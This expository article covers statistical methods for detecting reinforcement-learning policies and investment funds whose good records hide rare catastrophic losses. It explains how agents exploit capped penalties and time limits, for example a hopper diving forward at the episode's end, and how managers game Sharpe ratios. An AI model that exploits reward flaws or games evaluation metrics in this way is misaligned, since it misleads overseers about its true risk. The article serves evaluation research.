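# Detecting Learned Policies That Hide Tail Risk Behind Good Track Records

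## The problem: steady gains that hide a rare large loss

Tail risk is the risk of a rare, very large loss, named after the thin far ends, or tails, of a probability distribution. Someone who takes on tail risk in exchange for small regular payments will show good results nearly all the time. Skill produces the same pattern, so anyone who judges only by past results can easily mistake one for the other.

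For example, a company that insures houses against hurricanes collects premiums every year and pays out little in most years. After ten calm years it looks very profitable, whether or not it charged enough to cover a hurricane. Selling this insurance can be reasonable. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, points out that catastrophe reinsurers, which insure other insurers against disasters, take on exactly this risk as their business, but they calculate the probabilities of loss and hold capital to match. The problem arises when someone counts the premiums but ignores the possible hurricane losses.

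The same trade exists in financial markets. A put option is a contract that pays its holder when a price falls below a set level. Its seller earns a small fee and bears the rare large loss. According to Lo, selling puts whose set level is far below the current market price is a well-known trick among unscrupulous fund managers who want an impressive record quickly.

A program that learns by trial and error can end up in the same position as a put seller, even if it never trades options. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) lists ordinary business examples, such as a stockout that loses a customer and a reserve that falls short of a claim. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) suppose that the harm from one self-driving car accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. On that assumption, a car that crashes more than once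 every 100 million miles is worse than no car, yet it can still go years without a crash.

### The terms

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses its actions. An episode is one complete run of a task. RL researchers call the sum of rewards over an episode the "return", but in finance a return is the proportional gain or loss over a period. Below, "return" has the financial meaning, and "total reward" means the RL sum.

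The Sharpe ratio, the standard score for an investment record, is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* distinguishes the historical version, which uses actual returns, from the original, which uses expected returns. The rest of this section depends on that difference. Skewness measures the asymmetry of returns and is strongly negative when large losses are rarer and bigger than large gains.

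Two further measures describe only the bad end of the distribution. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss exceeded only in the worst q% of cases. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss within that worst q%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) built a method of portfolio choice around CVaR and gave three other names for it. Bank regulators use a fourth, expected shortfall. Rules published by the Bank for International Settlements require banks to compute it at the "97.5th percentile", which means the worst 2.5%. Other authors number the same level from the opposite end, so writing "worst 2.5%" avoids confusion.

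### Two invented policies

Suppose two agents each manage a budget, and the risk-free rate is zero. In each episode, Policy A either gains 0.55% or loses 0.45% of its budget, with equal probability. Policy B gains either nothing or 0.2%, also with equal probability, except that in 2 episodes per 1,000 it loses 90%.

Policy A has a mean return of 0.05% per episode. Policy B loses money on average. Its ordinary episodes return about 0.10% on average, but the crash costs 0.002 × 90% = 0.18% per episode, so its true mean is about −0.08%. Policy B is a hidden-tail policy, meaning its usual results are good because it takes on the risk of a rare, very large loss.

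Suppose each policy runs for 250 episodes. The chance that Policy B avoids a crash throughout is 0.998^250, or about 0.61, so an evaluator is more likely than not to see a clean record, meaning one in which the rare loss has not yet occurred. In that case, Policy B has typically grown its budget by about 28%, compared with 13% for Policy A, and has had no losing episodes.

| Per episode | Policy A, true values | Policy B, true values | Policy B, clean record |
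|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 0.05% | −0.08% | 0.10% |
| Standard deviation | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0.10% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.1 | −0.02 | 1.0 |
| Skewness | 0 | −22 | 0 |
| VaR, worst 5% | 0.45% | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.45% | 3.6% | 0 |

On the clean record, Policy B beats Policy A on every metric except skewness, where they tie. Skewness and CVaR would both reveal Policy B's crash risk, but only if they were calculated from the true distribution. Even then, VaR at the worst 5% would not capture the crash, because the crash happens less than 5% of the time.

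The example is less subtle than a real case would be. If each episode were one trading day, a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 per episode would annualize to about 16, which is high enough to put off a wary investor. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) advises suspecting that any strategy with a two-digit Sharpe ratio had access to future data. A hidden-tail policy with noisier gains would attract less suspicion.

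### How a learner gets to Policy B

A fund manager who sells puts may know the risk behind a good track record, but a learning algorithm can arrive at Policy B without that knowledge or any intent to deceive. This can happen in at least four ways, which call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, the rare loss never appears in training. Suppose a learner tries both policies for 250 episodes each and keeps the one with the higher average. About 60% of the time, its data will contain no crash, and it will then usually keep Policy B. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, attribute the difficulty of learning about catastrophic risk to this scarcity of observations in the far tail.

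Uesato and colleagues trained an agent to keep a simulated humanoid standing. Training took just under 300,000 episodes, and the finished agent fell about once in 110,000. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen far more often, so this is not a pure case of an unseen loss, but it shows how little evidence a finished policy's runs provide about its failures. When the researchers compared 50 versions of such an agent by plain repeated testing, 36 had never failed by the end, so the test could not rank those 36.

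More data would fix that problem, but it doesn't help when the loss occurs in training and the reward understates it. Suppose the designer of the budget task caps the penalty for any single episode at 10%. Policy B's average score is then about 0.08%, above Policy A's 0.05%, so a perfect learner with unlimited data will choose Policy B. Any cap below about 25% puts Policy B ahead.

Published reward functions for self-driving cars contain large errors of this kind. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compared the total reward that nine of them give a car for driving well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for staying parked. Seven of the nine gave a higher total to the trip that ended in a crash.

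The researchers then calculated, for each of the nine reward functions, how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. All nine rates were higher than the crash rate of legally drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17, and even the lowest was 2,000 times as high. One of the reward functions came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but a 2,000-fold gap leaves a lot of room for error.

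Designers have a reason to make penalties lenient, since an unskilled agent that faces the full penalty for a crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. But all eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by hand until they were satisfied with the agent's behavior, and that kind of tuning can only correct failures common enough for somebody to notice.

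The reward can also lack any penalty for the behaviour that leads up to the loss. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that if the reward penalises only collisions, a drive full of near-collisions gets the same score as a careful one.

Sometimes the reward function penalizes a loss correctly, but the loss arrives after the run has ended. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a toy problem called the Last Moment. The agent starts in a safe place where nothing happens. Jumping earns it 1 point but lands it in a trap with no exit, where it loses 1 point on every further step. The episode stops after a fixed number of steps. An agent that can observe the time remaining learns to wait until the final step and then jump, so it collects the point and the episode ends before it loses any.

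The same researchers saw similar behavior in a simulated one-legged hopper rewarded for distance. The agent that knew how much time remained learned to dive forward at the end. This is optimal within the time limit, but the hopper would have fallen to the ground if the simulation had continued.

Whether the dive counts as a fault therefore depends on whether the task really ends at the time limit. If the task would continue, Pardo and colleagues correct for the cutoff in training by having the algorithm add its own estimate of the rewards that would have followed. With this correction, a hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps.

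The remaining route needs no flaw in the training or the reward. A developer trains many candidates and keeps the one with the best record. Lo calculated how much this flatters the winner. Take a number of funds whose managers have no skill whatever, and score each by its return above the risk-free rate in one period, divided by its standard deviation. The true expected score of every fund is zero. Lo assumed independent, normally distributed scores and worked out what to expect from the best one:

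| Number of skill-free funds | Expected score of the best | Range covering 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −1.96 to 1.96 |
| 5 | 1.16 | −0.06 to 2.57 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.51 to 2.80 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.96 to 3.02 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.20 to 3.14 |

The best of 30 funds with no skill has an expected score of 2.04. As the pool grows, selection inflates the winner's score more, but the range of that score also narrows, so it looks more dependable.

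Lo's funds have no hidden tail, so the winner is merely lucky. When some policies do have hidden tails, selecting on track record is worse because it favors those policies. Suppose we run one copy of Policy B and 29 copies of Policy A for 250 episodes each, then pick the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. The best copy of Policy A will reach perhaps 0.23. Policy B has a 61% chance of avoiding a crash, and if it does, its ratio will be near 1.0 and it will be picked. With five copies of Policy B in the pool, the chance that one of them is picked rises to 99%.

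AI developers routinely select in this way, and the effect of luck is easy to see. Gencay had a language model propose 100 trading strategies and tested them on market data from 2017 to 2021. The best had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for buying and holding the same shares. On data from 2022 to 2025, which the search had not used, its ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for buying and holding. Gencay argues that "autonomy inflates the trial count" because the agent runs dozens of trials before its operator sees any results. Luck can also produce different results from two runs of the same candidate. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that changing only the random seed of a single model changed its final results by more than half the gap between the strongest and weakest models.

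Public rankings of AI models have the same problem in a milder form. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied a leaderboard of 173 models on 500 programming tasks and estimated that selection overstated the leaders' score by 0.9 percentage points, which is more than the typical margin by which a new model takes the lead. On Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, some companies privately tested many variants and published only the best. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing 20 variants this way added about 50 points to the top score. These results mean that the filter that favours Policy B is already in routine use, though they are not evidence that the ranked models hide tail risk.

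### What an evaluator can do that an investor cannot

An investor sees only one history of a fund's monthly returns, usually without knowing the strategy behind them, and can't rerun 1998 to see how else it might have gone. For an event with a 5% chance of happening each year, Lo calculates that an investor would need 475 years of data to estimate that probability with a standard error of one percentage point.

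An evaluator may be able to run a trained agent for 475 episodes in an afternoon. The evaluator can also place the agent in chosen starting states, reuse its training records and look inside the network. The choice of states can matter a great deal. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) compares policies trained to offset the risk of a financial option by trading. The policies performed alike in ordinary tests, but when the tests concentrated on extreme market outcomes, a policy trained with an explicit model of the tail made clearly smaller errors.

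These advantages are real but limited. Rerunning an agent in a simulator that leaves out the crash will produce clean records no matter how many times it is run. Choosing dangerous states to test requires some idea of which states are dangerous. Looking inside the agent may not reveal its risk either. Lo warns that an investor who can see every position a fund holds may still not see its risk, and a neural network's weights are much harder to read than a list of positions.

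Evidence on the limits of detection comes from mathematical results on records without losses, experiments with trained agents, the reported returns of real funds, and logs of AI agents at work. Many of the methods from finance have never been tested on trained agents, so the case for using them there rests on argument.

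## Theory: what a record without losses can prove

If an agent has completed 250 episodes without a crash, we can put an upper limit on its plausible crash rate, but we can't tell whether it is safe or has just been lucky.

### How high the failure rate could still be

Suppose an agent crashes with probability p in each episode, independently of the others. Its chance of completing n episodes without a crash is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound on the crash rate is the largest p for which that chance is at least 5%. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

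After 250 clean episodes the bound is 1.2%. Policy B crashes in 0.2% of episodes, so an agent that crashes six times as often could plausibly have the same clean record. Showing that Policy B's gamble at least breaks even would take about 2,700 clean episodes. Its usual gain of 0.1% per episode covers a 90% loss only if it crashes in fewer than 0.11% of episodes, and the bound doesn't fall that low until then.

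*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to safety tests that try to draw harmful replies out of an AI model. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful reply puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate. That is decent evidence against common failures, since 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a rate of 1%, but poor evidence about rare ones. If the true rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, the clean run multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. Similarly, an evaluator who begins at even odds between Policy B and a harmless lookalike should still put the chance of Policy B at 38% after 250 clean episodes.

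Kaur proposes using a test that separates safe from unsafe models more sharply. If a procedure elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one attempt that produces no harm provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts in the 1-in-1,000 case. Sampling methods that concentrate on dangerous cases also reduce the number of episodes needed.

Estimating a failure rate is harder than bounding it. If an event has probability p each year, the standard error of its observed frequency over T years is √(p(1 − p)/T). If p is 5%, reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes 475 years, which is Lo's figure. Even then, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 7%. Estimating Policy B's crash rate with the same relative precision would take about 12,500 episodes. A fast simulator could run that many, but at one episode per trading day they would take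 50 years.

A per-episode bound can also be falsely reassuring, because people deploy agents for many episodes. After 250 clean episodes, the upper bound at 95% confidence on the chance of at least one crash is 11% for the next 10 episodes and 95% for the next 250.

For tasks with several steps, the risk also depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider evaluators who want to show that an agent can't complete a dangerous task. The evaluators split the task into four milestones and watch the agent fail ten times at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, they can say with 97.5% confidence that its risk of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, they can make that claim for only 10 attempts.

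All of these figures assume that test conditions match deployment conditions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the test doesn't check it. They also show why average rates are not enough. Suppose a hidden condition holds in a fraction r of deployments and makes every attempt succeed. An agent that keeps its progress then completes two milestones in two attempts with probability r, whereas the probability would be r² if the attempts were independent. A market crash is a condition of this kind, so a thousand trading episodes from one calm year contain almost no information about crashes.

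An evaluator may also worry about kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) points out that, without assumptions about the inputs, no useful upper bound on their total probability exists before testing begins. There could always be so many rare kinds that the test misses nearly all of them. The paper's method instead updates the bound as results come in, so testing can stop once the bound falls below a chosen threshold.

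### A fund that passes the usual test without skill

The rule of three uses only the number of clean episodes, not how much the agent earned in them. But investors usually ask whether a fund's gains show skill. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) describes a fund that produces impressive gains with no skill.

The fund starts with $1. Its manager picks a target, say $2, and a number of periods, say ten. In each period the fund takes a gamble that multiplies its value by 2^(1/10), a gain of 7.2%, with probability 1/2^(1/10), or 93.3%. Otherwise it loses everything. The gamble is fair because 2^(1/10) × 1/2^(1/10) = 1, so the fund's expected value stays at $1. Its chance of surviving all ten periods is (1/2^(1/10))^10, or one half. In general, such a fund reaches G times its starting value with probability 1/G, however many periods the manager uses.

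Options make such gambles easy to arrange. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) imagine a manager named Oz who raises $100 million. Oz sells 111 contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% probability happens within the year. At a fair price of $100,000 each, the sales bring in about $11 million, so the fund can just cover the full payout. Oz puts the money in Treasury bills that yield 4%.

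There is a 90% chance that the event doesn't happen and the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million. Otherwise the buyers take $111 million and the investors keep $4.5 million. Oz has a 59% chance of lasting five years without a crash. At the usual fee of 2% of assets plus 20% of gains above the benchmark, Oz's expected earnings over those years exceed $19 million.

A manager who fakes a smaller gain is even harder to catch. Faking an extra 3% a year leaves a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 55% chance of lasting twenty. Daily reports wouldn't help investors, since the manager could fake a correspondingly small gain every day and be just as likely to survive.

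The usual test of a fund's skill uses regression to remove the part of its returns that moves with the market, then checks whether the average of the remainder, called alpha, is above zero. The t-statistic is that average divided by its standard error, and a value above 2 normally counts as good evidence of skill. Foster, Stine and Young ran the test on an invented Piggyback Fund, which holds the S&P 500 stock index and every six months takes an options gamble that either multiplies the fund's value by 1.02 or, with a 2% chance, bankrupts it. On a record with no bankruptcy, the fund's t-statistic is 17.05.

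A chart of the Piggyback Fund's returns would look suspicious because the boosts arrive on a schedule. But Foster and colleagues also describe a version whose returns look normally distributed. Every month, the manager boosts the fund by about 0.33%, with some random variation, and accepts a matching 0.33% chance of bankruptcy. Such a fund lasts about 25 years on average. Until it fails, the t-test shows an alpha of about 4% a year with very high confidence.

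The t-test fails here because it estimates uncertainty from the spread of the recorded returns, which don't yet include the bankruptcy. The same error favors Policy B. Its clean record has a mean equal to its standard deviation, so after 250 episodes its t-statistic is √250, or about 15.8.

### The compound alpha test

Foster and colleagues replace the t-test with a test, based on Markov's inequality, that allows for the worst losses the record could have missed. Suppose a fund starts with $1 and its manager has no skill, so its expected final value is at most $1. If the fund reached $20 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would contribute more than $1 to the expected value. Losses in the other cases couldn't offset this, because a fund can't be worth less than zero. A fund without skill therefore grows twentyfold at most 5% of the time.

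To apply the compound alpha test (CAT), an investor subtracts the risk-free rate from each period's return and removes the part that moves with the market. The investor then allows for the cost of insurance against losing more than 100% in any period, and compounds what remains. The p-value is 1 divided by the final value of each dollar invested, so significance at the 5% level requires twentyfold growth.

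A threshold below twentyfold growth wouldn't be safe. With the construction above, a fund with no skill can reach twenty times its starting value with a probability of exactly 5%. If investors accepted tenfold growth, it could fool them 10% of the time.

CAT is closely related to the rule of three. Suppose a fund gains a fixed fraction g in each clean period and loses everything in a crash. If its manager has no skill, the crash probability per period must be at least 1 − 1/(1 + g), or the gains would outweigh the losses on average. At that minimum probability, the chance of n clean periods in a row is 1/(1 + g)^n, which is CAT's p-value. For this kind of fund, CAT tests whether the clean record is long enough to rule out a crash rate that would cancel the gains.

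| Record | t-statistic | Growth after adjustment | CAT p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkshire Hathaway, 1976–2010 | 3.92 | 79-fold | 0.013 |
| Piggyback Fund | 17.05 | about 7-fold | 0.14 |
| Policy B, 250 clean episodes | 15.8 | 1.28-fold | 0.78 |
| Policy A, typical 250 episodes | 1.6 | 1.13-fold | 0.89 |

Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, passes at the 5% level, but the Piggyback Fund fails. The t-test ranked the Piggyback Fund above Berkshire. The version of the Piggyback Fund with normal-looking returns also fails, with a p-value of about 0.37 after 25 years.

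To pass, Policy B has to grow its clean record twentyfold, which takes about 3,000 episodes. It has only a 0.25% chance of avoiding a crash for that long, well below the 5% that the test allows, because its gamble is worse than fair.

The test doesn't certify Policy A either, even though Policy A has a real edge. After 250 episodes its p-value is typically 0.89, slightly worse than Policy B's, and at its usual growth rate it would need about 6,100 episodes to pass. CAT keeps an evaluator from being impressed by Policy B, but over 250 episodes it gives no reason to prefer Policy A.

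An evaluator who has picked the best of several agents needs even stronger evidence. A standard adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates. The best of 30 agents would then have to grow 600-fold, which would take about 6,400 episodes with a clean record like Policy B's.

### Leverage and the choice of final value

Twentyfold growth is hard for a good but cautious manager to achieve. Foster and colleagues reduce this problem by testing a hypothetical version of the fund that borrows money to multiply its bets. If returns are lognormal (the logarithm of the fund's growth follows a normal distribution) and their variance is known, the best choice of leverage makes CAT equivalent to requiring a t-type statistic above √(2 ln(1/p)). At the 5% level, that threshold is 2.45, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary one-sided test.

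Under those assumptions, CAT's loss of detection ability also has a proven limit. At the 1% significance level, the chance that the ordinary test detects skill but CAT does not is at most about 28%. This limit shrinks toward zero as the required significance gets stricter.

In practice nobody knows the variance in advance, so the leveraged test divides the starting money among several levels of leverage and averages the final values. For Berkshire, with levels from one to five, the average was $1,057 per dollar after the cost of insurance, which gives a p-value of 0.00095. However, the paper acknowledges that Berkshire was chosen because of its famous record. If it is treated as the best of 500 stocks, the corrected p-value is 0.475.

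With twenty times leverage, Policy A would gain 11% or lose 9% in each episode, and it would typically pass after about 600 episodes instead of 6,100. But this is valid only if no single episode can lose more than 5% before leverage, and the evaluator doesn't know whether that is true of an agent with a clean record.

For Berkshire, the options market provides the information missing from the track record, because an investor can buy protection against a large loss at a known price. At five times leverage, paying for this protection cut Berkshire's final value from $305 to $33. The leveraged test could not be applied to the Piggyback Fund, because there was no way to insure its returns.

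AI agents have no comparable insurance market, but a developer may be able to impose a limit from outside, such as a payment system that stops an agent from losing more than 5% of its budget in an episode. If the limit always holds, leverage becomes legitimate. Such a limit would also remove the hidden tail, so the developer would no longer need to detect it, and Policy B would become a good policy with a true mean of about 0.09% per episode.

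CAT uses only the final value, although a stronger result exists. By the martingale maximal inequality, wealth in a series of fair bets has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching twenty times its starting value. The same three authors based an earlier version, *A Martingale Test for Alpha*, on that result. They dropped it because the step that removes market movements can be gamed.

Their example is a fund that holds twice the market's exposure from 1926 to mid-1968, then bets against the market with the same leverage until the end of 2010. Over the whole record its correlation with the market is zero, so the regression removes nothing. By mid-1968 the fund had grown 226-fold, only because stocks had risen. A test based on the maximum would give it a p-value of 0.0044, although its manager had shown no skill. The second half of the record erases that advantage, so a test based on the final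 value doesn't wrongly indicate skill.

The maximum is safe to use when the evaluator compares results directly with a fixed benchmark, without adjusting for correlation. *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns* (2012) takes this simpler approach and assumes only that a manager without skill can't expect to beat the benchmark in any period, given everything that has happened before. This is useful for testing agents because the evaluator can check the total after every episode and stop as soon as it reaches twenty.

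### Why fees don't separate skill from imitation

Foster and Young examined the obvious ways to pay managers that might make imitating a good record unprofitable, and found that none of them works. Their argument starts from how easily a record can be imitated. If a skilled manager multiplies investors' money by G relative to the benchmark, an unskilled one can copy that record with probability 1/G. For a skilled manager who adds 3% a year for ten years, 1/G is 0.74, so the imitator can expect at least 74% of the skilled manager's fees.

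Postponing the fee until the end doesn't change this. Suppose the benchmark doubles in ten years and the manager receives 20% of the final excess gain. An imitator who fakes returns of 3% a year above the benchmark has a 74% chance of collecting about 14% of the fund's initial value, and otherwise gets nothing. Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund also leaves the ratio between the two managers' expected wealth at 1/G, and managers can often offset their stake with trades elsewhere.

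Penalties look more promising because only the imitator expects to pay them, but a penalty is enforceable only if the manager sets aside money to cover it. *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2016) gives a simple example of the consequences. A skilled manager earns 5% with certainty, while an imitator earns 5% with probability 1/1.05 and otherwise loses everything. Each manages $100 million and receives 2% of the final value. To deter the imitator, the investor demands a deposit of $42 million, which the manager forfeits after a loss.

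The imitator's expected fee is $2 million, and the expected loss of the deposit is also $2 million, so the job is no longer worth taking. But the skilled manager could have earned 5% on the $42 million, or $2.1 million, which equals the skilled manager's whole fee. A smaller deposit attracts both managers, and a larger one deters both. Foster and Young prove that no penalty can deter the imitator without also deterring the skilled manager, if managers care only about expected wealth.

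The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using only their histories of returns. Clawbacks, which take back earlier bonuses after a loss, also fail unless investors can see the manager's positions and strategy. This result applies only to pay schemes, and the paper notes that some performance measures can't be manipulated. The manipulation-proof performance measure (MPPM), which scores returns by a risk-averse utility, was designed to be one of them.

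Two replies to Foster and Young challenge the deposit argument by lowering the deposit's cost to a skilled manager. Matsushima (2010) observes in *Incentives in Hedge Funds* that the result assumes no capital gains tax. With a tax, skilled managers keep less of what they earn on their own money, so they give up less by leaving it on deposit. Lagziel and Lehrer propose pooling the managers' deposits and redistributing them according to performance, so that the imitators' lost deposits compensate the skilled managers. Their scheme works only if no manager can more than double the money in one period.

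The deposit argument mostly does not apply to an agent in training. The agent has no savings it could invest elsewhere, and a large negative reward for crashing does not lower the total reward of a policy that never crashes. The remaining difficulty is that the crash may be too rare to appear in training.

The result applies to anyone who promotes agents on their records alone. An agent with no skill that takes fair gambles can match Policy B's typical growth of 28% with probability 1/1.28, or 78%, so a rule that promotes agents with such records will usually promote the imitator. The result may apply even more directly to companies that sell agents and charge by results. Such a company is in the same position as Oz, because it collects fees while the agent does well and can close or change its name after a disaster. None of these works tests the comparison with Oz, but the deposit argument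 carries over if the company could have invested its deposit profitably.

### Using the test on agents

CAT was designed for funds, and its guarantee depends on losses that can't exceed 100%. An agent's losses can easily exceed that limit. A delivery robot that injures someone, or a coding agent that deletes a customer's database, may cost its owner many times the budget for the task.

Suppose an agent usually gains 0.1% of its budget per episode but loses ten times the budget about once in 10,000 episodes, which cancels the gains on average. After 3,000 episodes without a loss, its budget has grown twentyfold on paper. The agent has a 74% chance of getting that far, so the test would be wrong about it 74% of the time instead of 5%. To restore the guarantee, the evaluator has to measure gains against enough capital to cover the worst loss. The usual gain is then only 0.01% per episode, and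 passing takes about 30,000 episodes without a loss.

Many agents begin each task with the same resources and never reinvest what they earn, but an evaluator can still compound their proportional results on paper by multiplying them together. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that the product of a trader's returns is valid evidence against the claim that the trader makes no profit on average, even when the returns depend on one another in complicated ways. The book calls such a quantity an e-value, meaning a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true. Markov's inequality then gives the same twentyfold threshold.

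The method also works for scores that aren't returns. The evaluator starts with imaginary capital and, before each result, stakes a fraction of it on a good score. If the scores have a known lower limit and the agent is no better than the benchmark, the capital doesn't grow on average. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) uses such bets to test whether an AI model's average risk is below a set level.

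*Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) gives an example with working AI agents. The agents propose investment factors, which are rules that rank stocks by some characteristic to try to predict returns. A fixed betting test that the agents can't alter decides which factors enter the portfolio, using only market data from after each proposal. Over runs of seven to ten years on Chinese stocks, with a simple script making the proposals, the betting test admitted about 12 factors per run that turned out too weak to be worth trading. Three looser tests modeled on common practice admitted between 86 and 196 such factors.

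The protection was slow, taking about 500 trading days to admit a genuine factor, and the finished portfolio's alpha was indistinguishable from zero. The bets were also on the correlation between predicted and actual rankings, which always lies between −1 and 1. This meets the mathematical requirement for a bounded score but reveals little about tail risk. A strategy could rank stocks well on most days and lose a very large amount on one bad day, yet that day's score could be no lower than −1. Capping a score to make the test valid can hide the same losses as capping a reward in training.

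Finally, the evaluator needs a benchmark. Investors can use the risk-free rate and the market, but it's often unclear what an agent without skill would achieve. For the budget agents, the benchmark so far has been to leave the money idle. If a simple fixed rule would have earned 0.05% per episode, Policy A has no edge, and Policy B would need about 6,000 clean episodes to pass instead of 3,000.

Evaluators may want to adjust the benchmark for each task's difficulty, as investors adjust for the market. If they estimate the adjustment from the agent's own full record, they would reopen the loophole in the 1926–2010 example, because an agent could do well on easy tasks early and offset them later. Fixing the adjustment before the first episode avoids this.

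## Theory: performance scores built to resist gaming

The compound alpha test assesses a single record. An evaluator choosing among several agents also needs a score to rank them, usually the Sharpe ratio. An unskilled trader can raise a Sharpe ratio in several ways, and finance researchers have worked out how much each one can raise it.

### Selling the best and worst outcomes

An unusually large gain can lower the Sharpe ratio, because it increases the standard deviation just as a large loss does. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this with an imaginary analyst who always knows which companies will do best within each industry. From 1981 to 1999, buying the better half of every industry and betting against the worse half would have gained 64% a year on average, and never less than 46%. Yet the Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26, because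 the gains varied from year to year. Capping every year's gain at that of the worst year would have made the ratio infinite, because the returns would no longer have varied.

A manager can get paid to do something close to this by selling options. A call option pays its holder when a price rises above a set level, so a manager who owns shares and sells calls on them gives up the largest gains in exchange for a fee. Selling puts brings in a second fee and adds rare large losses.

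The best possible mixture has an exact formula. For each market outcome i, let p_i be its true probability and q_i the probability implied by option prices. Insurance against a crash usually costs more than it pays out on average, so q_i is higher than p_i in a crash and lower in a boom. Among all payoffs with average excess return m (the return above the risk-free rate), the one with the highest Sharpe ratio is

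x_i = m + (m/S²) × (1 − q_i/p_i), where S² = Σ(q_i²/p_i) − 1

and S is the highest ratio anyone can reach. In a strong boom q_i/p_i approaches zero, so the excess return never exceeds m + m/S². In a crash q_i/p_i can grow without limit, and the loss grows with it.

Goetzmann and colleagues applied this to a stock index with expected growth of 15% a year, volatility of 15% and an interest rate of 5%:

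| Strategy over one year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Hold the index | 0.631 |
| Hold the index, sell calls at one price level | 0.731 |
| Hold the index, sell calls at one level and puts at another | 0.743 |
| Best possible payoff | 0.748 |

The best payoff with the same expected return as the index never gains more than about 36% in a year. It loses about 43% if the index falls by 20%, and more than the whole investment if the index falls by 30%.

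Gaming raises the ratio by only 19% when crashes are included at their true frequency, as they are here. With monthly returns, it barely raises the ratio at all, from 0.192 to 0.194. This result may not justify scoring over short periods, because the calculation assumes lognormal returns, which make a huge loss within a single month practically impossible.

Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, describes a manager who sells an option at the start of the period and keeps all the money in risk-free assets. If the option expires worthless, the fund has a positive excess return with no variation, so its Sharpe ratio is infinite. Since this outcome has a positive probability, the expected measured ratio is infinite too.

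Investors have lost money this way. Goetzmann and colleagues describe Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that claimed in 1998 to have the best Sharpe ratio in its industry. According to press reports, its manager promised steady monthly profits unless stocks fell more than 30%, which is roughly what a seller of puts can offer. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

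### Changing risk in response to results

A manager can also game the Sharpe ratio without options, by changing the amount of risk partway through the scoring period. The ratio depends on how far each return lies from the average of the whole record, so the best choice for the remaining months depends on what has already happened. If the record so far has a positive average excess return m_h and a Sharpe ratio S_h, and the best ratio available from now on is S, Goetzmann and colleagues show that the manager should aim for a future average of

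m_h × (1 + 1/S_h²) / (1 + 1/S²).

Suppose past returns had a standard deviation of 15% and S is 0.6. A manager who has averaged 14% should now aim for only 8%, with a standard deviation of about 13%. One who has averaged 2% should aim for 30%, with a standard deviation of about 50%. After a negative average, the manager should borrow as much as possible. If the bad stretch took up 40% of the scoring period, borrowing this much brings the expected ratio for the whole record close to 0.43, however bad the stretch was. The manager needs no knowledge of where the market is going to make any of these changes.

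Doubling is a cruder version of the same idea. After each loss the trader borrows to take a bigger position, so that one gain will recover all earlier losses. In *Informationless Trading*, Brown, Gallagher and colleagues (2004) calculated the results for a year of doubling on an index much like the one above. Across all outcomes, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.046, compared with 0.698 for holding the index. But 99.61% of doublers finished the year without losing more than twice their starting position, and among them the ratio was 1.96.

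The same researchers obtained the daily trades of 40 successful Australian share funds. About a quarter of the funds showed statistically significant signs of doubling in individual stocks, but there was very little sign of it in the funds' overall exposure to shares. The pattern was most common where managers received annual bonuses and senior staff held no large stake in the business. The managers may not have been gaming deliberately, since people often take bigger gambles to win back a loss. The funds' returns alone did not provide enough evidence to reveal the pattern. An evaluator with an agent's action log could similarly check for bets that grow after losses.

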